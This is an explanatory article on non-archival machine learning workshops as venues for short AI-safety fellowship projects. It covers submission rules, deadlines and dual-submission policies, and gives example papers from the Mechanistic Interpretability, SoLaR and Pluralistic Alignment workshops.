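# Non-archival safety workshops at machine learning conferences as outlets for short research projects

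## What a non-archival workshop is and how it differs from the main conference

A machine learning workshop is a one-day event that runs alongside a large conference. It has its own organisers, call for papers and reviewers, and usually keeps to one topic, such as the interpretability of neural networks or the security of AI agents. Most workshops are non-archival. Reviewers read the papers and the authors present them, but the workshop does not publish them in formal proceedings, so the authors can still submit the same work elsewhere. The three big machine learning conferences all host workshops: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, in December), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning, in July) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations, in spring).

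People who are new to AI safety research often come to these workshops through a fellowship, a fixed-term programme in which they work on a research project mentored by a researcher in the field. Most fellowships last ten to thirteen weeks and expect a workshop paper, a report, or a preprint (a paper posted publicly before or without peer review, usually on arXiv) at the end. Some add an extension phase of further funded work. Ten to thirteen weeks is very little time to produce a paper of the size that a main conference expects. One small, properly tested result is a more realistic aim, and workshops accept papers of that size.

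### Conferences in place of journals

Machine learning researchers send their finished papers to conferences, whereas researchers in most sciences send them to journals. The main conference is the central programme of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. It takes full papers once a year, has several reviewers read each one without knowing who wrote it, and publishes the ones it accepts. ICML promises in its 2026 call for papers to include accepted papers in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), a series of conference volumes. A paper in such a series is archival, which means that it counts as published and other conferences will normally refuse it.

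Machine learning also has journals, which the field treats as equal to conferences. ICLR's 2027 list of venues whose authors qualify as reviewers puts the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* on the same line as NeurIPS and ICML, and it includes no workshops. NeurIPS also includes journal papers in its programme, 88 of them in 2026, so that more people will see them.

Getting into a main conference is slow and uncertain. ICLR 2026 received 19,809 submissions and accepted 5,343, or 27%, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, a third-party count. Under the timetable in ICLR's author guide, authors submitted up to nine pages of main text, answered reviewers in a public discussion of about three weeks, and waited four months in all for a decision. For 2027, ICLR also limits newcomers by letting each author join only one submission on which nobody has published at a listed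 venue. The limit doesn't apply to a paper that a fellow writes with a mentor who has published at one of those venues.

A non-archival workshop gives researchers a poster, an audience and a day of conversation, but no publication. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, describes a workshop as an "informal, dynamic venue for discussion of work in progress". The main conference publishes the papers it accepts, and in 2026 ICML made attendance optional for their authors.

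### From a proposal to a poster

To start a workshop, a group of researchers writes a proposal. All three conferences capped the group at eight people in 2026. For NeurIPS, the organisers get three pages to describe the topic, speakers, schedule and expected audience, and two more to describe themselves and their reviewers. If they have run the workshop before, they must report how many papers were submitted, how many they accepted and how many people attended. The conference's workshop chairs then choose among the proposals.

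Once a workshop is accepted, its organisers put out a call for papers. Authors should read it closely, because the conferences leave most important decisions to the organisers, including page limits, tracks and review criteria. Four pages is a common limit. The organisers of AI-Native Academia, a NeurIPS 2026 workshop on how AI is changing academic publishing, invited papers of up to four pages in one track and up to nine in another, both non-archival.

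Authors submit through OpenReview, the website where conferences and workshops handle submissions and often display accepted papers. NeurIPS requires its workshops to use it. NeurIPS (2026) warns in its *Main Track Handbook* that a new OpenReview profile without an institutional email address can take up to two weeks to activate, so a fellow without such an address who opens an account in the last week may miss the deadline.

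The organisers recruit the reviewers themselves. Zamzmi and colleagues ask them to find enough people for each paper to get three reviews and for nobody to review more than three papers. A workshop therefore needs at least as many reviewers as submissions, so a call that draws 200 papers needs at least 200 reviewers. The organisers have to estimate that number in the proposal, nearly three months before the papers arrive. The figures appear in the instructions for writing the proposal rather than in the list of hard requirements, and the guidance sets no penalty for falling short. ICML and ICLR set no number of reviews for workshop papers.

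Reviewers also have to work fast. The 2026 calendars left about a month at NeurIPS and ICLR, and three weeks at ICML, between the suggested submission date and the deadline for notifying authors. None of the three conferences asks its workshops to let authors reply to their reviews.

Review criteria vary between workshops. Jennifer Williams's announcement of *ICLR 2025 workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, a workshop on negative results, listed rigour, novelty, clarity, reproducibility and depth of insight, which is close to a main-conference standard. The AI for Peace Workshop, also at ICLR, had a track for previously published work in which the organisers checked only eligibility and relevance. Papers accepted by either route count as ICLR workshop acceptances, so that description alone does not show how strictly a paper was reviewed.

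NeurIPS bars organisers from submitting papers to their own workshop, along with anyone who has a personal conflict of interest with them, such as an organiser's doctoral student or postdoc. Its main-track handbook counts co-writing original research in the past three years as a personal conflict, so a fellow whose mentor is an organiser has to send their joint paper elsewhere. For 2026, ICLR asks only that organisers take no part in assessing submissions from their own organisation.

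Notification dates are strict. The NeurIPS chairs may withhold free tickets from a workshop that misses its date, or cancel the workshop if its organisers stop responding. ICLR's 2027 *Call for Workshops* explains that the date matters most to contributors who need financial assistance or a visa letter.

Most accepted authors then present a poster, and a few give a short talk. A NeurIPS workshop lasts seven to nine hours. At most one hour may be remote, and only in an emergency, so somebody has to travel. The organisers decide how much of the day goes to contributed papers. Zamzmi and colleagues complain about past proposals with a dozen or more invited speakers and ask for more time for posters, contributed talks and open discussion. In its call for workshops, ICML promises each workshop a room, a few microphones, a panel table and tape for putting up the posters.

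### Room for small results

ICLR has done more than the other two to make space for short projects. In 2023 and 2024 it ran a separate Tiny Papers Track for two-page papers. According to ICLR's *Tiny Papers in 2025*, the track was meant for under-represented, under-resourced and "budding" researchers who might not yet have the means to produce a full paper. In 2025 ICLR closed the track and moved short papers to the workshops.

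Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, in *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, encourage every workshop to open a track for tiny or short papers, and they are specific about what belongs there:

- an implementation and evaluation of a simple, unpublished idea
- a modest but self-contained theoretical result
- a follow-up experiment on a published paper, or a re-analysis of it
- a fresh perspective on an existing publication

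The workshops exclude AI-generated papers from these tracks, though authors may use AI assistance. A main-conference reviewer could easily reject most of that list as too slight, but it is the kind of work one person can finish in ten weeks with a mentor's help. Page limits and criteria vary by workshop.

### What non-archival status permits

All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, Zamzmi and colleagues write, and the organisers decide only whether to display accepted papers on OpenReview or another site. ICLR has no blanket rule. Araujo and colleagues write that good workshops note the archival status of their submissions. Authors need to know this because the status varies. For example, the organisers of the workshop that Williams announced gave accepted authors the option of publishing in PMLR. ICML's call for workshops contains no rule on archival status.

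For an author, the main benefit of non-archival status is an exemption from the ban on dual submission. Dual submission means having the same work under review at two venues at once, and the main conferences forbid it, along with the resubmission of published work. All three exempt workshop papers:

- NeurIPS permits dual submission to non-archival workshops. It treats an author's other archival submissions as prior work, which can make a new paper look too incremental to accept, and a non-archival workshop paper does not count against its authors in that way.
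- ICML accepts papers that their authors have presented, or are presenting, at workshops without published proceedings. The two can therefore overlap, and nobody has to wait for the workshop to end.
- ICLR accepts papers from workshops too, and defines workshops for this purpose as venues without publication proceedings.

Under ICLR's definition, an ICLR workshop paper counts as published if its author chooses to include it in PMLR. The author then cannot submit substantially the same paper to ICLR's main conference the following year.

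A workshop paper can reveal its authors' identities to main-conference reviewers, who are not supposed to know whose paper they are reading. Accepted workshop papers are often public under their authors' names, and ICLR requires its workshops to make them public on OpenReview. To protect anonymity, NeurIPS tells reviewers who have seen similar work at a workshop not to mention the workshop paper in their reviews, and ICML tells authors who have posted a version under their own names not to refer to it in the submission.

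The exemption has limits because the next venue applies its own rule and is not bound by the workshop's non-archival status. A workshop paper may later become a conference paper, but Zamzmi and colleagues bar NeurIPS workshops from presenting work that has already appeared at conferences on machine learning or related fields. They also bar papers from the main NeurIPS programme, even as part of an invited talk. ICLR says only that its workshops should not "primarily" be a venue for published work, which leaves room for a track like the one at the AI for Peace Workshop.

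Sending one paper to several workshops is also risky. The organisers of ML4PhysicalSciences, a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning in the physical sciences, reject without review any paper they find at more than one NeurIPS workshop (*Submission instructions and review process*). A fellow who submits the same four-page paper to three workshops to improve the odds of acceptance may have it accepted by none.

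BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, shows what the archival alternative looks like. It belongs to EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing, where workshops commonly publish proceedings. Under BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2026, authors could choose between two main forms:

| | Archival paper | Non-archival extended abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 8 pages | 2 pages |
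| Content | Completed, unpublished research | Work in progress, or work from another venue |
| Review | Double-blind | Not double-blind |
| Afterwards | In the ACL Anthology; no publication elsewhere | Not in the proceedings |

Authors may submit an archival paper to BlackboxNLP while it is under review at another venue, if that venue agrees, but they must withdraw it from the other venue once BlackboxNLP accepts it. A fellow with eight solid pages must therefore choose between the archival track, which gives a proper publication within months but rules out NeurIPS or ICLR for that paper, and a two-page abstract, which does not count as a publication but keeps those conferences open. Under the *Call for Papers* for WiNLP, another EMNLP workshop, authors choose archival status separately from length, so even a long paper can stay non-archival.

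### How a workshop wins its place

No workshop has a permanent slot. Even the organisers of a successful workshop have to apply again the next year and compete with all the other applicants, and in 2026 most proposals failed. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 477 proposals. ICML accepted 44 of 247, according to its two workshop chairs (Neu and Paquette, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*). ICLR accepted 40 of 135 valid proposals (ICLR, 2026).

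| Conference, 2026 | Valid proposals | Accepted | Share | Who assessed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 454 | 102 | 22% | At least two reviewers each, then the chairs |
| ICML | 247 | 44 | 18% | The two chairs alone |
| ICLR | 135 | 40 | 30% | At least three reviewers each, then the chairs |

These percentages are acceptance rates for workshop proposals, not papers. None of the three conferences sets an acceptance rate for papers within a workshop, so even organisers who beat four out of five competing proposals can be as lenient or strict with papers as they like.

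The shares also depend heavily on venue space. ICLR states that the number of available rooms determined its total number of workshops. It had doubled that total the year before, from 20 to 40, when it reported moving to two days of workshops. NeurIPS spread its 102 workshops over three cities, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. Demand keeps rising, and ICML proposals grew by roughly two thirds, from about 150 in 2025 to 247 in 2026.

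Either Neu or Paquette read each proposal and rejected it if it had any shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers or vague roles for the organisers. That left about 70, all of which, they write, would have made great workshops. They then grouped these by topic, compared them side by side, read them all again and settled the list over several video calls, partly on their "personal taste as scientists". They rejected more than a third of the shortlist at this stage, so a good workshop can be missing from the programme for a year even if its proposal had no shortcomings.

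Proposals on crowded topics fare worst. At least 60 of the ICML proposals had a variation of "agentic AI" in the title, and the chairs accepted only a handful of them. Safety has a similar problem. In its advice to organisers, ICML uses "AI Safety" as its example of a topic that may interest many people but probably won't distinguish a proposal from others, and recommends something like "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts" instead. AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, gives the same advice with the same two examples.

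The lists of accepted workshops fit that advice. In 2026, safety research appears under narrow titles: "Mechanistic Interpretability", "Technical AI Governance Research" and "Pluralistic Alignment" at ICML, and "Foundations of Language Model Security" and "Interpretability as a Science" at NeurIPS. Neither conference has a workshop called simply "AI Safety". The right workshop for a fellow is therefore often one whose title doesn't mention safety, and a project that falls between the narrow themes may not clearly fit any workshop in a given year.

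ICML tells organisers that a proposal for a workshop's first or perhaps second edition is more likely to be accepted than one for its tenth, because it wants to give new groups and themes a turn. NeurIPS and ICLR say that being part of a series neither helps nor hurts a proposal.

Conferences also select their workshops late. For the 2026 conferences, workshop organisers were due to receive decisions five weeks before the suggested paper submission date at ICML, seven weeks before it at NeurIPS and under nine weeks before it at ICLR. Authors could wait longer for a public list. Neu and Paquette posted ICML's on 6 April and ICLR posted its own on 13 January, each less than three weeks before the suggested date. All these gaps are shorter than a ten-week fellowship, so a fellow aiming for the next round of workshops usually has to choose a project before anyone knows which workshops will be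 held.

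## The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a neural network's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) to find out what produces its behaviour. Many hope to catch failures, such as deception, that tests of a model's outputs can miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this motive.

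### Three editions in two years

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, Neel Nanda (2024) announced the first academic workshop on the subject. Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, called the workshop a "lagging indicator" that the field was gaining legitimacy. The organisers received 143 submissions and accepted 93, or 65%. According to the schedule on the workshop's 2024 site, those papers took up half of an eight-hour day, with an hour of talks, an hour of shorter spotlights and two hours of posters.

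The workshop's second edition, at NeurIPS 2025, drew 320 submissions and over 600 attendees. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third edition, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the attendance figure. Neu and Paquette decided case by case whether to admit a returning workshop or let a new group run one on the same topic.

| | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
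| Place and month | Vienna, July | San Diego, December | Seoul, July |
| Paper deadline | 29 May | 22 August | 8 May |
| Submissions | 143 | 320 | 801 |
| Work with another venue | Under review elsewhere, but not yet accepted | Includes papers under review at NeurIPS | Includes papers under review at NeurIPS or accepted at ICML |

By 2026 the workshop had outgrown its space, which had room for about 200 posters, or a quarter of the submissions. The organisers didn't want to reject good papers for lack of room, so they accepted the ones that didn't fit as virtual posters. A virtual poster is still an acceptance, but its author misses most of the conversation. The organisers also rejected 59 submissions before review for incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references.

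Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the 2026 programme around a dispute between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability. Pragmatic researchers look inside a model to solve a particular safety problem, while ambitious ones want a complete account of its mechanisms. A fellow with ten weeks can contribute usefully to either, but can hope to finish only a pragmatic project.

### What the calls ask for

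The organisers accepted short papers of up to four pages and long papers of up to eight pages in 2024 and nine in 2025. In 2024 they allowed unlimited references and appendices, but reviewers did not have to read them. Four pages hold about one claim, the experiment behind it and a couple of figures. A fellow therefore needs to put the decisive comparison in the main text and move extra prompts, additional models and failed attempts to the appendix. The longer format makes more sense for someone who joined a mentor's existing project and has several experiments behind one claim.

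Reviewers in 2024 assessed originality and novelty, technical strength, and relevance. For the second edition, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited all submissions that "convincingly argue for why they further the field", which the organisers defined as advancing our ability to understand neural networks through their internal states. A later notice from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) promised "an expansive view" of what that could mean. The criterion allows many types of contribution, but authors have to explain why their results matter. A small result needs a careful explanation, and a fellow who spends all four pages on the method will probably fail to give one.

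The 2024 organisers also welcomed rigorous negative results, open-source software, datasets, coding tutorials and clear explanations of poorly explained ideas. A fellow whose main hypothesis fails in week eight therefore still has a result worth submitting if the test was sensitive enough to detect a real effect.

The workshop's rules on papers submitted to or accepted by other venues loosened over time. In 2024 the organisers allowed papers under review elsewhere and papers from other non-archival workshops, but not papers already accepted by a peer-reviewed conference or journal. The workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited unpublished work, papers under review at NeurIPS and papers already accepted to the ICML main conference.

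Most fellows benefit mainly from the invitation to submit unpublished work, because they can send ten weeks of results straight to the workshop without a preprint or an earlier venue. The provision for NeurIPS submissions helps fellows whose projects have already grown into full papers. In 2026, they could discuss their work in Seoul while NeurIPS was still reviewing it. In 2025, the workshop was held at NeurIPS, so a fellow whose paper was rejected by the main conference could still present it there as a workshop poster.

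Admitting accepted ICML papers helps newcomers less. It brings in experienced authors, but four-page papers then share limited poster space with full papers that have passed main-conference review. The organisers of the Actionable Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2025 reviewed the two groups separately. They gave new work a double-blind review with no chance for authors to reply, and checked accepted ICML papers only for relevance.

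Anyone who waits for the call for papers has little time to prepare a submission. The 2026 organisers announced it on 8 April, a month before the deadline. A fellow who finished a ten-week project on deadline day would have started at the end of February and been in the sixth week when the call appeared. The organisers promised decisions by 12 June, four weeks before the workshop.

### Why interpretability suits short projects

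In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda (2025) calls mechanistic interpretability unusually easy to learn alone because it has plenty of teaching material, modest computing needs and short feedback loops. Nanda advises beginners to spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, then move to sprints of one or two weeks. Nanda also mentors in MATS, a fellowship that had a ten-week research phase in summer 2024. Many applicants new to the field try a small project over a weekend.

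One exercise in the guide gives a sense of the scale. A student has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then runs both sets through GPT-2 Small, an old and freely available model. The student averages each set's activations at a middle layer and subtracts the sad average from the happy one. The result is a "steering vector", a list of numbers that the student adds to the model's activations while it writes new text. Another model then rates how happy the text sounds. If the ratings go up, changing the activations has changed the model's behaviour, which is better evidence than a correlation.

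All of this requires access to the model's activations, which open-weight models provide and closed commercial ones generally do not. The supply of good open models therefore largely determines what a fellow can study. In September 2025 Nanda recommended Qwen3, a family of open models in a wide range of sizes.

Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments run entirely on a computer and researchers can test the findings causally. These features also help a human researcher with ten weeks, who does not have to recruit participants or wait for a laboratory and can replace a failed idea the next day. Nanda suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything.

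Tan adds that by 2025 the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. Fast experiments make it easy to collect results, including wrong ones.

### Where short projects go wrong

In their first call for papers, in 2024, the organisers acknowledged the criticism that researchers concentrate on cherry-picked toy tasks, and asked for cases in which interpretability wins a "fair fight" against strong alternatives such as fine-tuning. Such cases have been hard to find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, researchers who tried to use their maps of a model's internal features for practical tasks such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods.

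The simpler method is often a linear probe, a basic classifier trained to read one fact from a model's activations. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described himself as "a big convert to probes" and called them a boring technique that actually works. Reviewers can therefore easily criticize a new method that isn't compared with a probe. Probes are also quick to train, so a weak baseline is hard to excuse by citing a lack of time.

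Studying only one small model is easier to justify, because larger models cost more and take longer to run, but it limits what a paper can claim. The 2024 organisers noted that techniques for editing or pruning a model often have unintended side effects, especially in larger models, so a clean result on a small model may not carry over. Repeating the main experiment on a second model size from the same family would give a first indication of whether it does.

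Replication is also a concern. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their inconsistent methods prevented a proper comparison. Lan and colleagues complain that the field has no standard way to audit experiments. Barez and colleagues report calls for falsifiable, reproducible claims. They also list instability across random seeds among the problems of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into interpretable features. A feature found in one training run may therefore be missing from the next.

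A fellow can't settle these questions in ten weeks, but can realistically run three seeds and publish the code and exact prompts. A paper that makes one modest claim and includes those checks is more useful than one that makes five claims, each based on a single run.

### What one sprint produced

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026), a paper on ICML's 2026 programme by two MATS fellows and their collaborators, shows how much a short project can do. The team set out to repair a tool that others had recently invented. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025), a paper for the ICML main conference, introduced the method and reported that it matched or outperformed specialised tools on most tests.

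*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reported a series of negative results, including vague and invented answers. The oracles are also hard to evaluate because of what Bauer and colleagues call text inversion. An oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, and its answer then reveals nothing that a reader of the text couldn't have worked out.

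The fellows' question was whether better training would reduce these faults. They worked with Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, and made four changes to the original training recipe:

- They replaced the training questions. Another language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations.
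- They had the oracle predict text that the target model had written itself, instead of text from the web.
- They gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one.
- They increased the strength with which they fed the activations in.

They tested the changes separately, then added them one by one, training every version on 50 million tokens. To score the results, they built AObench, a set of tests for what a good oracle should be able to do. The full recipe raised the chance-corrected score from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions helped most, raising the score to 0.310 on their own, averaged over three seeds.

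The paper calls these gains in capability "marginal", although they look large, and puts more weight on the oracle being easier to use. Its answers became more specific, and it made up less. The benchmark was the team's own and still unfinished, and the paper warns that the language models grading open-ended answers were noisy. On a set of narrow tasks, the team could train oracles that matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

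The most important doubt is in a footnote. Early in the project, the team trained a comparison model that received the preceding text but no activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison once and were too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. They write that if the result held up on every task, oracles would still help researchers find out what a particular activation contains, but would be no more useful for monitoring a model than reading its text.

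A longer project should have started by running that comparison properly on every task. It could also have covered other models and used more varied material, since the reasoning texts were disproportionately mathematical. An accompanying post, also titled *Building Better Activation Oracles*, describes several weeks of work and further attempts with reinforcement learning that produced no significant gains.

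More time might also have settled whether using several layers helps. The abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* on ICML's site describes using several layers as a preliminary negative result that did little for the test scores, but the June preprint attributes a gain of about 0.05 to using five layers. Anyone building on a workshop paper would do well to check for another version.

The fellows also had a good starting point. Bauer and De Schamphelaere ran all the experiments and wrote the paper, but Niclas Luick supplied and first developed the idea of using several layers. Karvonen, lead author on the original method, was their mentor, and Nanda was the senior mentor. Someone working alone would probably have needed much of the ten weeks to reach that point.

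### Who runs it and what they gain

Most of the seven organisers in 2024 were from universities, including Oxford, Tel Aviv, Berkeley and MIT. The committee for the second edition had thirteen members (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). It included Stefan Heimersheim of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation; Lawrence Chan of METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models; and Matthew Wearden, the London director of MATS. It also included academics from Harvard, Northeastern, Imperial, Berkeley and Oxford.

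As far as is known, the organisers didn't divide the work by affiliation. Jemima Jones led operations in 2025, and Nanda signed the call for papers on the committee's behalf. Lee, a postdoc at Harvard during the second edition, proposed the third with Arcuschin Moreno. The 2025 organisers asked anyone who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper to volunteer as a reviewer, so a fellow with a single paper was eligible.

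People from safety organisations mainly gain academic standing for work that often appears first on blogs and company websites. Nanda also mentioned field building in the 2024 announcement, and a programme like MATS has an obvious interest in a venue that takes short papers. Academics gain easier contact with industry researchers. The 2024 organisers complained that the two groups worked in separate circles, each with slightly different notation and terminology. The groups do already collaborate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several safety organisations and universities including MIT and Harvard.

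The organisers try to help people meet, which benefits fellows who arrive without knowing anyone. Before the 2025 edition, they opened a public directory and invited researchers to join so that they could arrange meetings in the days before the event (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Sign up for the mech interp workshop directory!*, 2025).

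## The workshops on responsible language models and pluralistic alignment

Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) and the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop bring safety researchers together with people from ethics, social science, law and policy, whereas the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop brings together academics and safety researchers who already share a method. Both SoLaR and the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop accept papers without experiments, so they are especially useful to a fellow whose ten weeks end in an argument or a policy proposal.

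### SoLaR

The SoLaR workshop was first held at NeurIPS on 16 December 2023. NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023) lists twelve organisers, including David Krueger and Samuel Bowman, who work on AI safety, and Su Lin Blodgett, who studies social bias in language technology. They wanted researchers to address the harms of language models from the early stages of development, and hoped to attract people committed to fairness, equity, accountability, transparency and safety. That list covers both AI ethics and AI safety researchers, who often work separately. Ethics researchers mostly study the harm that existing systems do to particular groups of people, while much of the safety community worries about what more capable systems might do later.

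The workshop returned to NeurIPS in 2024 and held its third edition in Montreal at COLM, a conference on language modelling (SoLaR, 2025). It is unclear whether a fourth took place in 2026. The acceptance rate is also unclear. NeurIPS lists 60 papers for the first edition, including 16 spotlights, but not the number of submissions.

The organisers kept almost the same rules in 2024 and 2025. Authors had up to five pages, excluding references, and at least two reviewers read each paper without knowing who wrote it. The technical track took experiments, algorithms and mathematical theory on topics such as privacy, bias, red teaming and interpretability. The sociotechnical track took qualitative studies, policy proposals and conceptual work, for example on regulation, the labour market or the philosophy of alignment. Position papers, which argue for a view about what people should do, could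 go to either track.

Each track had its own reviewers, which matters for legal and philosophical papers because they don't have the baselines and error bars that a machine learning reviewer would look for. SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025) offers a rough test: a paper that would suit FAccT or AIES, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI, also suits the sociotechnical track.

The organisers refused scientific papers that had already appeared at an archival venue, but welcomed non-scientific ones if the venue was outside mainstream machine learning. At SoLaR, a fellow could therefore present a policy paper published in a law journal, but not an experiment published in the ICML proceedings.

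### What the move to COLM did to the deadline

The change of host moved the deadline forward by eleven weeks. The 2024 dates below come from SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024).

| | NeurIPS 2024 | COLM 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper deadline | 14 September | 27 June, after an extension |
| Decisions | 9 October | 24 July |
| Workshop | 14 December | 10 October |
| Main conferences where the paper could also be under review | NeurIPS 2024, ICLR 2025 | COLM 2025, NeurIPS 2025 |

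For a fellow who started a ten-week project on Monday 9 June 2025, SoLaR's deadline fell at the end of the third week, when they might have had a question and some pilot data but hardly a paper. The deadline for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, held at NeurIPS that year, was 22 August, a week after the project ended. Under SoLaR's 2024 dates, the same fellow would have had about four weeks after the project to write it up.

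A fellow had to start by 18 April, seven weeks before the organisers opened submissions, to fit in ten weeks of work before 27 June. But the early date suited people who had worked through the spring. They received reviews on 24 July and had four weeks to revise before the NeurIPS workshop deadlines in late August. Organisers have to compete for a place every year, so a fellow can't safely plan a project around the previous edition's dates, or even its host.

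### The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop

Developers commonly align a language model by showing people pairs of answers, asking which they prefer, and training the model towards the preferred ones. People disagree about which answers are better, but the usual methods combine their preferences into a single score. Researchers working on pluralistic alignment look for ways to account for the different values behind these disagreements.

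In a paper at the first SoLaR, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that standard preference learning combines people's judgements according to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. The rule does not account for how strongly anyone feels. Suppose six annotators in ten slightly prefer a blunt answer to a gentler one, and the other four find the blunt answer deeply offensive. The blunt answer wins 60% of the comparisons, so the model learns to give it, although averaging the strength of people's preferences could favour the gentler one. They also showed that annotators can have a reason to misreport their preferences. As a remedy, they proposed estimating a range of possible scores for each answer, which makes hidden disagreement visible.

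The first Pluralistic Alignment Workshop took place at NeurIPS 2024, and the second at ICML in Seoul on 11 July 2026. ICML's *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* describes current alignment methods as insufficient for the conflicting values of diverse populations, and proposes borrowing from established ways of governing and building consensus.

For its second edition, the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop (2026) invited academic papers, position papers, policy papers and work in progress, all non-archival. The suggested topics included:

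- how to handle disagreement between annotators
- how to use existing surveys of human values in the design of AI systems
- what to do about values that some cultural groups find offensive
- how democratic processes could bring diverse values into AI systems

Papers had to have between four and eight pages of content, so a two-page tiny paper would not have qualified.

The organisers promised at least three reviews per paper and scheduled decisions for 22 May, two weeks after the deadline. To cope with the number of submissions, they required one author of each paper to review for the workshop. A fellow who submitted alone would have had to review other papers within days. Reviewing is useful practice, but the rule also meant that some of the fellow's own reviewers were probably just as new to the field.

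The organisers announced the call on 22 March, almost seven weeks before the 8 May deadline. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *Open calls for papers*, a third-party list of deadlines, gave 3 May. The organisers may have extended the deadline, and their own site is the safer source. Their schedule had four 45-minute keynotes, a panel and 90 minutes for posters, but no talks on submitted papers.

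### Which short projects fit

A project suitable for SoLaR can be small. Nine of the 60 papers at the first workshop argue for a position, propose a policy or develop a concept without running an experiment.

*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, by Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, is a typical conceptual argument. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually for a particular purpose. The paper reviews research that makes this cheaper or makes it easier for several groups to share the cost, and argues that easier fine-tuning will help malicious groups and make it less clear who is responsible for harm. The authors acknowledge that they did not evaluate the benefits, but the organisers still made the paper a spotlight. Two of the four authors, Chan and Krueger, also organised the workshop. NeurIPS's 2026 rules would have required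 them to submit the paper elsewhere.

Policy analysis projects can be just as small. Ezell and Loeb examined how US federal agencies oversee products already in use, as precedents for a possible regulator of general-purpose AI. Two people can do this sort of work from public documents, with no computing budget.

The workshops also accepted small surveys. Hebenstreit, Praas and Samwald searched the literature for principles to guide and evaluate language models, reduced the 220 they found to 37, and asked a small group of experts how important each one was. The study was preliminary, as they acknowledged, which would probably have counted against it at a main conference.

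One of the smallest experiments had a single author, Mengxin Wang, and tested a single model, GPT-3.5. It used the Allais paradox, a classic test of how people choose between gambles. Many people prefer a certain prize to a gamble with a higher average payoff, but reverse their preference when the experimenter removes the same chance of winning from both options. This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which anything common to both options should not affect the choice. GPT-3.5 violated the axiom too, but in the opposite direction, which is a reason not to substitute a model's answers for human ones. The organisers also made this paper a spotlight.

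### Competition from the position-paper tracks

Conceptual arguments are easier to place at a main conference than they once were. ICML ran a separate track for position papers in 2026 and promised to include the accepted ones in its proceedings. It told reviewers to consider whether a position was compelling and deserved more exposure, even if they disagreed with it. The suggested subjects included copyright, regulation and research ethics, which overlap heavily with SoLaR's. NeurIPS received 657 submissions when it opened its own position paper track.

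A fellow with a finished argument can instead choose the main-conference track, which offers a real publication but has stricter requirements. ICML requires a position to be non-obvious, falsifiable and defensible against credible alternatives. The paper must address at least one serious opposing view in its main text and identify who should do what next. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning* would probably need a section on the benefits of open models to meet that standard. NeurIPS rejected 140 of its 657 submissions (21%) before full review, for reasons that included arguments the chairs had trouble understanding and titles that did not reflect the argument.

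Other short projects still have no obvious venue at the main conference. Hebenstreit and colleagues don't advocate anything in their survey, and ICML directs technical research without a real position to the main track, where a small preliminary study would compete with full papers. Unfinished work has the same problem. A policy analysis could qualify as a position paper, but only if it ends with a recommendation that someone could reasonably dispute.

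Timing is the other difference. Both routes led to the same conference in Seoul, but their deadlines were more than three months apart:

| | ICML position-paper track | Pluralistic Alignment Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper due | 28 January 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
| Work in progress | Not a category | Accepted |
| Opposing views | Required in the main text | No stated requirement |
| Afterwards | In the proceedings | Non-archival |

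A fellow who started in February had missed the first deadline but could make the second. Because the workshop is non-archival, the fellow could later submit a longer version of the same argument to a position-paper track. With luck, the workshop's reviewers and audience would have raised the objections that the fellow needs to address in it.

### What arXiv's rule leaves a workshop author

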